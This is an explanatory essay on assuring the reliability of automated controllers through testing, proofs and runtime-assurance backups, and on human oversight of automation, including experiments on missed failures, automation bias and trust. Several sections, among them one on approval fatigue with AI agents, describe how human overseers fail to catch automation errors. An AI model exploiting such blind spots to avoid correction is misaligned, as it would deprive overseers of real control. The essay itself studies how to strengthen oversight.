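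The more recent *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) uses a method in which engineers state only the few beliefs they can defend, instead of a complete prior. The method considers every prior consistent with those beliefs, so the conclusion does not depend on details made up for convenience. When the target is very low, however, the conclusion still depends heavily on the stated beliefs.

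Suppose engineers are 90% sure that a controller has no dangerous fault, and think that a faulty one would fail once in 100 million hours. Its expected failure rate is one in a billion hours, so it meets the aviation target before any testing. After 3 million hours without a failure, the chance they give to a dangerous fault falls only from 10% to 9.7%. If a faulty controller would instead fail once in a million hours, the same test reduces that chance to about half a percent. Testing is good at ruling out faults that cause frequent failures, but for faults that cause rare ones, the Bayesian argument is only as strong as the engineers' reasons for being 90% sure at the start.

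### What a proof covers

Formal proof could provide such reasons. A formal proof shows mathematically that code has a stated property for every input in a defined range, and another program can check the proof. The rule of three does not apply to that property, because the proof does not depend on how many inputs a tester has tried.

In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that no such problem yet existed. For decades afterwards, a large part of the difficulty was the amount of work proofs required. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). In October 2026 Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that the AI model Claude had proved security properties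 of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. It wrote a billion lines in the proof language Rocq for the project, according to Keles's *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026).

People can trust such a proof without trusting the AI that wrote it. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the proof checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. The checker is a small program that people can verify separately. This largely answers Littlewood and Strigini's objection that proofs themselves contain mistakes.

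Proofs that take little work also help when software changes. A thousand hours of testing may provide little evidence about the next version, but if an AI system can prove the same property again after each update, each new version is guaranteed to have it. Repeating the proof was impractical when each one took years.

A proof guarantees only the stated property, and only under its assumptions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 test programs across the 123 libraries, for inputs under 64 megabytes, running on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. Under those conditions, each test program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. A controller with that property could still hold a steam valve open when it should close it, because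 that mistake is not a crash.

Somebody therefore has to write down what the controller should do. Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, writes that verification requires a property to verify, and that TLA+, a language for describing designs, cannot express some properties at all. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, write that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the bottleneck is now specifying the right property and modelling the system correctly.

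Littlewood and Strigini considered this the more fundamental problem, since a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, not to the physical product. Before the explosion at Louisville, engineers could have proved that the program always commanded the vent valve to open at a certain pressure. The proof would have been correct and the computer would have sent the command, but the valve would still have stuck. A proof about the code also could not have revealed that the emergency relief system was too small. A proof is a strong reason to trust the software to follow its specification, but trusting the reactor also requires evidence about its valves, its thermometers and the hot sugar inside it.

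### A simple backup for a complex controller

Some controllers are too complicated to prove correct, or have no precise specification to prove them against. Engineers can leave such a controller in charge and add a small, verified safeguard, an arrangement known as runtime assurance. A monitor repeatedly checks the state of the plant. The complex controller keeps running as long as a backup controller could still bring the plant to safety from that state. When the plant is about to enter a state from which the backup could not recover it, the monitor disconnects the complex controller and the backup takes over.

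On a caramel reactor, the complex controller might adjust the heat to get the best colour from each batch. The monitor would watch temperature and pressure, and the backup would close the steam valve and turn on the cooling water. Engineers would then need to prove only that the monitor and the backup work, which might be a few hundred lines of code. They would also have to know the temperature at which the sugar produces heat faster than the coils can remove it, because switching to the backup after that point would be too late. Nobody at the Louisville plant had this knowledge, which comes from chemistry.

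Simplicity also makes the reliability of the pair easier to calculate. Burns and Littlewood's *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems* builds on an approach that Littlewood developed with Rushby. In this approach, one channel has a low failure rate, and the other is simple enough that engineers can argue that it contains no faults and estimate the probability that they are wrong. If the complex channel fails on one demand in 10,000, and the simple one has a 1% chance of containing a fault, the pair fails on at most about one demand in a million. Engineers can multiply the two numbers without measuring how often both channels fail together, because a channel with no faults never fails, however hard the case.

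They cannot do this with two ordinary programs. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Some inputs are harder to handle, so several programmers tend to get them wrong. Testing may not expose the problem, either. If two programs each failed once in 100,000 hours, and their failures were independent, both would fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would probably not show a joint failure.

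A verified backup can also share weaknesses with the main controller that lie outside the code. If both rely on the same thermometer and it sticks at a low reading, both will treat hot syrup as cool. And a backup can take over when nothing is wrong. Shutting off the steam unnecessarily spoils a batch of caramel, but disconnecting a working flight controller close to the ground could be fatal. The value of a backup, whether a person or a computer, therefore depends on both its false alarms and the real problems it misses.

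### When a human overseer reduces harm

Three numbers give a simple model of a human overseer. Let *f* be the rate at which the automation fails in a way that would cause harm, *m* the probability that the human does not catch such a failure in time, and *g* the rate at which the human causes harm by intervening when the automation was working properly. Without a human, harm occurs at rate *f*. With one, it occurs at the rate:

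*fm* + *g*

The human helps only if this is less than *f*, or equivalently if *f*(1 − *m*) exceeds *g*. This means the failures the human catches must outnumber the accidents the human causes.

The two cases below are illustrative, with invented rates per hour.

| | Less reliable automation | More reliable automation |
|---|---|---|
| Automation's failure rate, *f* | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| Chance the human misses a failure, *m* | 0.3 | 0.6 |
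| Rate of harmful interventions, *g* | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Combined rate, *fm* + *g* | 0.00004 | 0.0000106 |
| Effect of adding the human | 60% less harm | About ten times as much harm |

In the second case the human still catches 40% of the failures, but the automation fails once in a million hours and the human causes an accident once in 100,000 hours. Even an overseer who caught every failure would make this installation about ten times more dangerous.

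The easiest remedy is often to reduce *g*, which designers can do by restricting what the overseer can do. If the human in the second case caused harm only once in 10 million hours, the combined rate would fall to 0.0000007, which is 30% lower than the rate for the automation alone. Airbus's hard limits on the flight envelope are partly an attempt to reduce *g*. Rogers objected, in effect, that they would increase *m*, because a pilot might need to pull more than 2.5 times the force of gravity to clear a hillside.

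The model counts every harm as equally bad, although a person may prevent the worst accidents and cause mostly minor ones. It also ignores the faults that operators notice and report long before they become dangerous, which would lower *f*. *m* has to be the miss rate for failures that the automation actually has. An operator might catch 90% of the faults in a training exercise but far fewer of the real ones, if the real ones happen in situations that confuse both computers and people.

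Testing a human overseer has the same limits as testing software. To prove that the overseer in the second case does more good than harm, a company would have to show that *g* is below 0.0000004. By the rule of three, that takes 7.5 million hours of supervision without a harmful intervention, or more than 850 years for one control room. A company that keeps a human because nobody has proved the computer safe usually has no proof that the human makes it safer.

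### Bainbridge's ironies

In the table, the human misses more failures when the automation is more reliable. *Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Bainbridge (1983), gives the classic argument for expecting this. Designers automate a process because they think the operator is unreliable, then leave the operator with the jobs they did not know how to automate. These are mainly watching the system and taking over when it fails, and automation makes both harder.

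Bainbridge cites studies in which even highly motivated people could not watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little was happening. Requiring the operator to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Good automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the controller can't adjust any further. And if the computer makes decisions faster than a person can and considers more factors, the operator can't check each decision as it is made and can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

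Taking over requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner makes it swing above and below the target. After months of watching, the experienced operator may be a beginner again. Operators also need an up-to-date picture of what the process is doing. In plants under manual control, some came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build one. An operator who has to act within a minute of an alarm has no such picture. Something unusual is probably wrong too, so the job takes more skill than normal running does.

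Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time depended on skills their operators had learned under manual control, and that later operators would lack those skills. The most reliable systems may therefore need the most spending on training, which goes further than Phister's advice about regular drills.

Lost practice probably increases both *m* and *g*, since an operator who is out of practice recognises failures more slowly and makes more mistakes when intervening. But in the table's second case, adding the human makes the installation more dangerous even if Bainbridge is wrong. If the human missed only 30% of failures there, as in the first case, the combined rate would be 0.0000103, still about ten times the rate without the human. Bainbridge's argument matters most when harmful interventions are rare. With *g* at one per 10 million hours, a human who misses 30% of failures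 reduces the harm by 60%, while one who misses 95% increases it slightly.

*Ironies of Automation* gives reasons and examples for why *m* rises as *f* falls, but it doesn't measure how strongly. Later experiments have measured how often people miss failures. The paper also describes ways to stop *m* from depending on *f*. Alarms can replace much of the watching, although somebody then has to notice when an alarm stops working. Operators can control the process by hand for part of each shift or practise on a simulator, so that their experience no longer depends on how often the real system fails. At one plant that Bainbridge knew of, operators on the night shift switched the process to manual unless managers were present. This seems to reflect distrust of the automation, and it may also have kept them in practice.

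None of these measures helps if there are only seconds to act. Bainbridge concluded that failures that fast need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs, and that nobody should build the process if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

### Fitts's list and unforeseen failures

The older way of choosing between a person and a machine was to compare their abilities and give each task to whichever was better at it. In 1951 a committee of the US National Research Council preparing for a national air traffic control system listed what each did better. People usually call this Fitts's list, after the psychologist Paul Fitts. *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014) reproduces an adapted version, in which machines are faster, more consistent and better at exact recall and deduction, while people are better at recognising patterns,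 coping with variation, reasoning from particular cases and using judgement.

The list is a poor argument for using people as monitors. It includes fatigue and inconsistency among human weaknesses, and both make people worse at watching for a rare fault. Its argument for a human backup is that people can use judgement in unusual situations.

Some of its entries have also gone out of date. In 2014 Cummings described following a traffic officer's gestures as extremely difficult for a driverless car, but driverless taxis have since carried passengers through city traffic. More seriously, the list treats tasks as separate. If a designer gives the computer all the routine work because it does that work better, the operator loses the practice that made them good at the difficult work. Bainbridge therefore thought dividing tasks by ability was no longer enough, and that designers also had to plan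 how the operator would keep those abilities.

The list still supports an important objection to replacing people, which is that they can deal with failures no designer anticipated. Cummings's example is the airliner that landed on the Hudson River in 2009 after losing thrust in both engines. The captain correctly judged that landing on the river was better than trying to reach an airport. The computers helped by trimming the aircraft and calculating the best gliding speed, which pilots find difficult to maintain. In the same year, iced airspeed sensors gave the crew of Air France 447 false readings, and the aircraft crashed. Cummings attributes the crash to pilots who lacked the knowledge or expertise to cope with the uncertainty. Two flights are too few to estimate *m* for unforeseen failures, but they do show that it is neither 0 nor 1.

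Machines can also handle some failures that nobody foresaw. A relief valve opens at a set pressure whether the cause is a stuck vent, a bad recipe or something no engineer has thought of. The designer has to foresee the dangerous condition but not every possible cause. People may also be unable to handle an unforeseen failure, as happened at Louisville.

Another invented example shows roughly how much the objection matters. Suppose the automation fails once in a million hours, and designers have foreseen 90% of those failures. A machine backup catches 99% of the foreseen failures and none of the others, which leaves about 11 harmful failures in every 100 million hours, 10 of them unforeseen. A human who caught half of the unforeseen ones would prevent 5, so adding the human would be worthwhile only if he or she caused harm less than once in 20 million hours. An attendant on a driverless train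 might meet that standard if the only control were an emergency brake, since an unnecessary stop seldom hurts anyone. A pilot would find it much harder to meet, because the controls needed to save an aircraft can also crash it.

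## Experiments on whether people notice when automation fails

The value of a human overseer depends heavily on *m*, the probability that they do not catch a failure in time. Psychologists have measured something close to *m* since the Second World War, first in people watching for rare signals and later in people watching machines.

### Watching for rare signals

During the Second World War, British airmen on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for the faint blips of German submarines. They were well trained and motivated, but they missed more blips the longer they watched. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies review, the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. In his Clock Test, a pointer moved in steps around a blank dial, and the person watching had to report the occasional double step. Accuracy fell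 by about 10% in the first half hour, then declined more slowly for the rest of the two-hour session. Many later experiments found the same pattern, with at least half of the loss in the first 15 minutes.

A 10% decline is smaller than one might expect from Bainbridge's half-hour limit on effective watching. How well people watch at the start may matter more than how much they decline. In some experiments where people monitored 6 to 36 sources, performance hardly declined over several hours, but they missed signals throughout.

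The decline can happen even when people are still paying attention. Signal detection theory separates sensitivity, which is how well an observer can tell a signal from background noise, from how much evidence the observer wants before reporting one. In many vigilance studies, sensitivity held steady but people came to want more evidence, so they also raised fewer false alarms. In the earlier model, *m* went up and *g*, the rate of harmful interventions, probably went down. The review suggests that people were learning how rare the signals were. Sensitivity seems to drop mainly in very demanding tasks, such as checking a rapid stream of events for faint signals.

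A short calculation shows why this caution can be reasonable. Suppose a certain gauge reading is 100 times likelier when a reactor's cooling has failed than when it is working. If the cooling fails on one batch in ten, an operator who sees the reading should put the chance of a failure at 92%. If it fails on one batch in 10,000, the chance is only about 1%. An alert, well-practised operator would therefore respond to fewer ambiguous signs of failure on the more reliable reactor, so *m* could rise as failures become rarer even without boredom or lost practice. But even a 1% chance of an explosion justifies walking to the reactor to check, so much depends on how easily the operator can do that.

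### Constant and varying reliability

People who oversee automation usually have other work to do. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested 40 people on a simple flight simulator. They tracked a target and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems, and they had to catch any malfunction the routine missed.

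*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the design in more detail, for a group of 24 adults. Sixteen malfunctions occurred on four gauges in every ten-minute block. The automated routine caught 14 of them in every block for some participants, caught 9 for others, and alternated between the two rates for the rest. Everyone did about equally well in the first block. After the fourth block, people with the alternating routine caught more than 80% of the malfunctions it missed, while people with a constant routine caught far fewer. The researchers then switched the routine off for the last 20 minutes. People who had used a constant routine improved once they had to catch every malfunction themselves, but they never did as well as the others.

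The results support Bainbridge only in part. People whose routine always caught 14 malfunctions did not miss a significantly larger share of its failures than people whose routine always caught 9, so *m* did not clearly rise as *f* fell. But the small size of the groups could have hidden a moderate difference, and even the better routine missed one malfunction in eight, which is far worse than anything a plant would install.

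The instructions may also have caused some of the complacency. The researchers told participants to concentrate on the two manual tasks because the third was automated, although they also told them to supervise the automated routine and said it was not completely reliable. Parasuraman and colleagues found that people detected failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, whether or not the routine's reliability varied. The participants evidently could monitor the gauges, but did so badly when they also had manual tasks to do.

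### The same events with and without an aid

To find out whether automation causes people to miss things, a researcher has to compare people who have it with people who don't. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes such an experiment, which Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999. In it, 80 students kept a symbol on a moving target, watched four gauges and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a point on a map. Half had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. There were 100 events over eight trials of about eight minutes each. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The researchers told the students that the aid could fail in both ways but that the gauges and the map were always right.

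Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, even though the gauges or map contradicted every one, and nearly a quarter of these students followed all six. They still did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100, compared with 83.7 for students without the aid.

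Those averages also show that adding a person to the aid raised the number of events handled correctly by about two-thirds of an event in 100. The aid was right on 88 events. Its users corrected about 5.6 of its 12 errors, by noticing an unannounced event or refusing a bad instruction, but they mishandled about 5 of the 88 events it got right. The students barely achieved what Gaube and colleagues call synergy, the most demanding kind of oversight, in which a person and a machine together outperform either alone.

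The students did this badly even though they didn't trust the aid very much. It announced 94% of events, but they guessed afterwards that it had announced about 81%. A survey of these students would have suggested that they needed persuading to use the aid more, when they already relied on it too much. Their errors were linked more closely to a feeling that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map than to trust. Students who reported more of that feeling made more errors of both kinds.

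Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits fly scenarios in which the automation could lead them into both kinds of error. Making some of the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who felt accountable, whether or not they had been made so, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may simply have been more careful people. When pilots described their decisions afterwards, they also tended to remember cues that they had expected but that had not been there, so a crew's sincere account of what the instruments showed may be wrong.

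### Attention, awareness and skill

The most direct explanation for these errors is that people shift their attention to the tasks that need it. This often makes sense, since checking a machine that is nearly always right takes time from other work. Alberdi (2009) objects to the term "over-reliance" because it can misdescribe why people fail to respond, and so lead to remedies that don't work. Someone who checks a reliable aid only occasionally may be dividing their time sensibly and still miss a serious failure.

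People can also miss things they look at directly. In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models that omit otherwise reportable safety signals*, Shin (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers pasted a matchbook-sized picture of a gorilla into a chest scan. Of the radiologists searching the scan for lung nodules, 83% did not report the gorilla, and many of them had looked straight at it. An overseer who checks every gauge may likewise miss a kind of fault they are not looking for.

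People also lose track of what an automated process is doing. Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human experts. When the system failed, participants who understood the situation less well took longer to decide what to do. Their understanding depended heavily on how much control they had kept. The experiment suggests that the most likely cause is passive processing, meaning that people who receive a decision understand the situation less well than people who have to work it out. If so, the problem would be hard to solve with a better display, because the operator could have all the information and still not have thought about it.

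Manual skill fades more slowly than awareness. Endsley lists both losses as reasons why people struggle to take over, and Bainbridge's argument depends on the loss of skill. Experiments that last an hour or two can show a loss of awareness, but they are far too short for a practised skill to fade. They therefore provide good evidence for Bainbridge's claims about monitoring, but almost none for her claims about lost skill.

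### Taking back control of a car

When an automated car signals its driver to take over, the driver does not have to detect the failure but still has to look up, understand the road and act. At 70 miles per hour, the car travels about 31 metres for each second this takes.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of 129 studies. Drivers took over sooner when the situation was more urgent and when they had been through a takeover earlier in the same experiment. A sound or vibration brought a quicker response than a purely visual request or no request. Drivers took longer to take over when they were holding a phone or doing something else that needed their eyes. Age had no consistent effect.

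According to Liang (2025), the same meta-analysis found that when drivers had more time to resume control, they took longer to do so but generally drove better afterward. A designer who judged a warning only by how quickly drivers took the wheel might therefore choose one that came too late.

Average takeover times also hide the slowest drivers. In their slides on the meta-analysis, *Transition from automated to manual driving*, Martens and Zhang (2020) point out that collisions come from the extremes. Studies with longer average takeover times had more variation between drivers, so conditions that slow the typical driver probably slow the slowest ones by more. Martens and Zhang add that the comparisons between studies are correlations and that participants knew they were in an experiment. Most of the studies tested the easier task, in which the car prompts the driver to take over, whereas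 the overseer in the Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, had to notice the danger without a prompt.

### What happens as automation does more

A system has a higher degree of automation when it takes on later steps of a job, from gathering information through to acting on it, or leaves the person less to do within each step. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, analysed 18 experiments that compared different degrees. As Johnson (2025) summarises it, more automation can improve performance and reduce workload while the system works, but people understand the situation less well and recover less well when the system fails.

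This is better evidence for Bainbridge than any single experiment in the group, because the pattern holds across different tasks and machines. It does not show that a high degree of automation does more harm overall. If a change makes failures ten times rarer and doubles the share the overseer misses, the rate of uncaught failures still falls by 80%. The comparison is less favorable to automation if the remaining failures are more serious or the overseer has less time to deal with them.

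Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such results can predict performance in complex workplaces. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, because their behaviour emerges from many interacting parts, and that researchers should derive principles from observing complex systems. This objection is somewhat persuasive for a nuclear control room, where a crew with procedures and hundreds of instruments shares the work, but less so for a driver alone in an automated car, whose situation is fairly close to that of a student in a simulator.

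### Overseeing AI systems

AI agents, programs that carry out many steps towards a goal by themselves, have made it common for users to oversee a program by approving certain actions before it takes them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people who receive many such requests stop reading them closely, which they call approval fatigue. They cite research in which experienced software developers trusted an agent's plan to describe what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The paper draws on reports and other people's studies, and does not measure how many harmful actions users miss when approving requests. The situation resembles that of Skitka's students, who could also have checked each instruction against something more reliable.

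Shin cites an experiment in which physicians who received wrong advice about chest X-rays performed roughly 40% worse than those who received correct advice. Because the comparison group had correct advice rather than none, some of that gap must come from the help the correct advice gave. Whether the advice was labeled as coming from an AI system or a human colleague made no difference. People may therefore be reluctant to overrule any adviser, in which case replacing the machine with an expert would not remove the problem.

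Shin's own experiments tested AI models instead of people. Each of 64 written radiology cases contained a lung nodule and a second, life-threatening finding. Four models nearly always mentioned the second finding when asked to report everything significant, but mentioned it in between 8% and 53% of cases when asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule. One flagship model in a wider set of seven was largely unaffected, so these figures don't describe AI in general.

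Omissions like these are especially hard for a human overseer to catch, because nothing in the report is wrong. In a smaller test with 24 cases, Shin had an independent AI critic look for anything important left out of the first answer, and the critic restored every missing finding. Asking a second system an open question takes little effort, and the test suggests this safeguard can work well when both systems have the full case.

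### Remedies that researchers have tried

Varying the machine's reliability in the gauge experiment helped people and improved the combined performance of person and machine. A company is unlikely to make a good controller fail more often to keep its operators alert, but it can simulate failures. The vigilance research gives some reason to expect this to work. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people who practised with frequent signals later detected more signals than people who practised with rare ones, even when both groups then faced the same signal rate. Drivers who had already experienced one takeover were also quicker at the next. Neither result shows how long the benefit lasts.

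Telling people to be careful did much less. In another experiment, Skitka tested 144 students, some alone and some in pairs, with the same kind of faulty aid. Some were told they could verify its instructions, and others that they had to. Others learned about the two kinds of error and how to avoid them. Half of all students also saw the word "Verify" beside each instruction. Only the lesson about errors had a significant effect. Students who received it followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those with ordinary training. None of the measures reduced the number of events students missed when the aid did not announce them.

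Adding a second person made no significant difference either. On average, participants missed 1.85 of six unannounced events, or 31%. If two people each missed 31% independently, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time. Their lapses evidently weren't independent, just as separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. The second student also had 75 multiplication problems to solve, representing a co-pilot's other duties, so a partner with nothing else to do might have helped more. Pairs of pilots in a related NASA simulation made these errors too, but that study had no pilots flying alone for comparison.

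Parasuraman and colleagues ran a more limited test of periodic manual control. They had 18 young adults alternate between ten minutes of doing three tasks by hand and ten minutes with one task automated, while six others had no automation. Automating one task improved performance on some of the others, though the benefit shrank with practice. People did not do significantly worse when they took the automated task back. Each group had only six people, and they went only ten minutes at a time without doing the automated task by hand, so the study is weak evidence about an operator who has not run a plant by hand since last year. The results suggest that frequent switching is not harmful in itself, which removes one objection to giving operators regular turns at manual control.

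Endsley and Kiris's results suggest leaving more of the decision to operators, so that they have to keep thinking about the process. The drawback is that routine performance tends to improve as the machine does more, according to the meta-analysis. This approach also can't help where a person is too slow to take part in the decision.

### How the laboratory differs from the workplace

Automation fails far more often in these experiments than in good industrial systems. The automated aid in Skitka's experiment failed 12 times in about 67 minutes, while an operator of a good industrial controller might wait years for a dangerous failure. People detect frequent signals better than rare ones, so the experiments probably understate how often real overseers miss a failure. This is likely the largest of the experiments' biases, and it grows as automation improves.

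However, both gauge experiments probably overstate how often people miss slow failures in chemical plants, because a fault that nobody noticed disappeared after ten seconds and counted as a miss. Most real faults persist or get worse until somebody sees them. In the Louisville reactor, the pressure rose for many minutes while people were watching it. Ten seconds is a more realistic limit for an aircraft near the ground.

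Experiments on students probably also overstate the errors, because professionals know their equipment and have more to lose. But the difference may be smaller than this suggests, since radiologists missed the gorilla and pilots followed faulty automation. Shin also cites research suggesting that expertise can make people more likely to overlook things they aren't looking for.

Short experiments can make people seem better or worse at noticing failures than real overseers are. Participants haven't lost skill or spent months watching a machine work without incident, both of which would make real overseers worse. Drivers who know that researchers are studying takeovers also presumably expect one, so they probably take over faster than drivers who have commuted in an automated car for a year without incident. But participants have little time to learn where a particular machine tends to fail,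 which an experienced operator may know very well.

Researchers can lengthen sessions and recruit professionals, but reproducing realistic failure rates is much harder. If a controller fails once in 10,000 hours, observing 100 failures would take about a million hours of supervision.

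## Experiments on how people come to trust or reject automation

Skitka's students could not turn off their automated aid, but plant operators can usually switch a controller off and do the work by hand. Their choice determines whether they benefit from a good controller and how long they leave a bad one running. Since the 1980s, psychologists have studied this choice mainly by having volunteers run simulated plants and asking them how much they trusted the equipment.

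### The simulated milk plant

The best-known of these experiments simulated a plant that pasteurised milk. Jieun Lee (2020) rebuilt the simulation and describes how it worked in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*. Raw milk ran into a vat, and a pump sent it through a heater. Milk that came out between 70°C and 85°C counted as output. Cooler milk went back to the vat, and hotter milk burned and went to waste. Volunteers set the heating by hand, but could control the pump themselves or leave it to an automatic controller.

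The faults were in the pump and its gauge. Depending on the version of the plant, the pump delivered exactly the target flow, 10% more every time, or an amount that varied at random around the target. The gauge was either accurate or wrong in one of the same two ways, which made nine versions in all.

Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, found that any sign of incompetence lowered operators' trust, even when the fault had no effect on the plant's overall performance. But a fault in one automatic component did not lower trust in an independent one. Operators used the automation they trusted and checked it less often, which makes its failures harder to catch.

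In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, John Lee (1992) tracked trust from trial to trial in a similar plant and found that a fault affected trust over several trials. According to Lee and See, most of the drop in trust came at once. After a brief fault, trust recovered gradually but not fully. When a fault was permanent, trust kept falling until operators understood the fault and learned to work around it.

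### Trust against self-confidence

Operators seemed to compare their trust in a controller with their confidence in doing the job by hand, so trust alone did not predict whether they would use it. Operators may therefore switch off a controller they trust fairly well because they trust themselves more, or keep a poor one running because they doubt themselves.

John Lee built a statistical model of how much operators used three automatic controllers, based on their trust, self-confidence, general leaning towards manual or automatic control, and past use of the automation. It accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in use. The fit is very good partly because operators tended to keep using the automation as much as they had before.

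Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, described the comparison step by step. Without its random variation, their formula for trust at step *n* is:

*T*ₙ = (1 − *s*)*T*ₙ₋₁ + *sB*ₙ

*B*ₙ is the operator's current belief about how capable the automation is, and *s* sets how quickly trust adjusts to that belief. Self-confidence, *C*, adjusts in the same way to the operator's belief about their own ability. The operator takes over when *T* − *C* falls below −*θ* and switches the automation back on when the difference rises above *θ*.

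Gao and Lee set *s* at 0.5 and *θ* at 0.27. Suppose that trust starts at 1, self-confidence stays at 0.7, and a fault lowers the operator's belief to 0.2. After one bad step, trust is 0.6 and the automation stays on. After a second bad step, trust is 0.4. That is 0.3 below self-confidence, which is more than *θ*, so the operator takes over. If the operator can then see that the fault has cleared, they switch back after five good steps.

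Because the two thresholds are some distance apart, people in the model rarely switch between manual and automatic control, and when they do, they switch completely. Gao and Lee compared the model with data from 24 people who ran a simulated orange-juice plant. These people tended to spend either all or none of a four-minute trial under automatic control. The model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variation, but Gao and Lee had chosen some of its settings to fit the same data, so this is weaker evidence than a successful prediction.

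People also seem to treat their own failures differently from the machine's. Lee and Moray (1992), in *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, studied disturbances that spoiled manual control as well as faults that made automatic control impossible. Operators took over when the automation failed, but very few switched to automatic when their own control was failing, even when staying in manual led to a catastrophic failure. Switching took no more keystrokes than another manual command. If real operators behave like this, they may be a reasonable safeguard when a controller fails, but automation is a poor safeguard against their own failures if somebody has to switch it on.

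Gao and Lee's volunteers, however, leaned towards automatic rather than manual control, perhaps because every trial began with automatic control switched on. People may choose a mode partly because it is already running.

Self-confidence can be badly calibrated too. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people had more confidence in themselves than in automation that was based on their own behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did. In another, a navigation aid's errors reduced trust more among drivers in a familiar city than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. The second result may be sensible, because a driver who knows the streets can do without the aid, but the first is hard to explain except as a bias.

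### What people base trust on

Lee and See divide the evidence for trusting a machine into three kinds. *Performance* is what the automation has done, including how often it has failed. *Process* is how it works and whether its method suits the situation. *Purpose* is what its designer meant it to do. An operator might trust the controller on a caramel reactor because it has run 500 good batches, because its rule for heating the syrup makes sense, or because the supplier designed it for caramel. Trust based on only one kind of evidence tends to be fragile.

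People tend to tolerate a fault better when they can anticipate its effects. In experiments that Lee and See review, a small fault with unpredictable effects lowered trust more than a large, constant one. People also kept relying on faulty automation when they knew about the fault beforehand. This is sensible, because an operator can correct for a pump that always delivers 10% too much.

What people hear about a machine can raise their trust in it even when the machine has not improved. People usually respond more slowly to a warning system that has given false alarms, but in one experiment a rumour that false alarms were rarer than they really were counteracted this slowing.

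Overall, a machine's performance probably matters most to whether people trust it. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock et al., 2011) found that trust depended more on the robot, especially its performance, than on the person using it.

It is less clear which evidence matters first. Muir and Moray found that trust initially depended mostly on faith, the expectation that the machine would cope with situations it had not yet met. Trust later depended more on how dependable the machine seemed, and finally on how predictable its actions were. *Revisiting human-machine trust* (Lee, Yamani and colleagues, 2021) repeated the experiment and found that dependability was the best predictor instead. The entry *Trust in automation. Part II* in FORRT's atlas of replications records the outcome as failed.

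Jieun Lee's thesis reports a version of this replication with 12 male students, three of whom let the plant crash and were excluded from the analysis. Among the other nine, a gauge that varied at random significantly lowered overall trust, from about 83 to 75 on a 100-point scale. The pump's faults did not significantly lower it, but nine people are too few to rule out a moderate effect. The students pasteurised at least 88% of the milk on average in every version of the plant, so they may have judged correctly that the faults hardly mattered. Three of the nine used only manual control of the pump and three used only automatic control, so most had little basis for comparing the two.

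The students spent much more time in automatic mode than Muir and Moray's operators had. Jieun Lee attributes this to people having become more familiar with automation since the 1980s. If that is right, the earlier operators were reluctant partly because automation was new to them, although the two groups may have differed in other ways.

### Regaining trust after a failure

Lee and See report that people's trust tends to depend on a machine's worst behaviour, and that early failures have a lasting effect. People trusted and used a system less if it had been unreliable at first and then improved. Trust sometimes falls sharply once reliability drops below a certain level, but estimates of that level range from 60% to 90%, so a designer can't rely on any one figure.

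Trust recovers only if people see the machine working again. An air traffic controller who ignores the radar can still see whether it is right, but an operator who takes over a pump can't see how the automatic controller would have run it. In Gao and Lee's model, when operators can't see an automatic controller working, their beliefs about it drift back towards their first impression, whatever its present condition. Someone who started with a poor opinion may therefore leave a repaired controller switched off and never find out that it works.

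One remedy is for the controller to keep calculating while a person does the work, so that the person can compare its recommendations with what happened. Phister's plan for handing over control in stages included such a period before the computer took charge, and a plant could repeat it after a failure.

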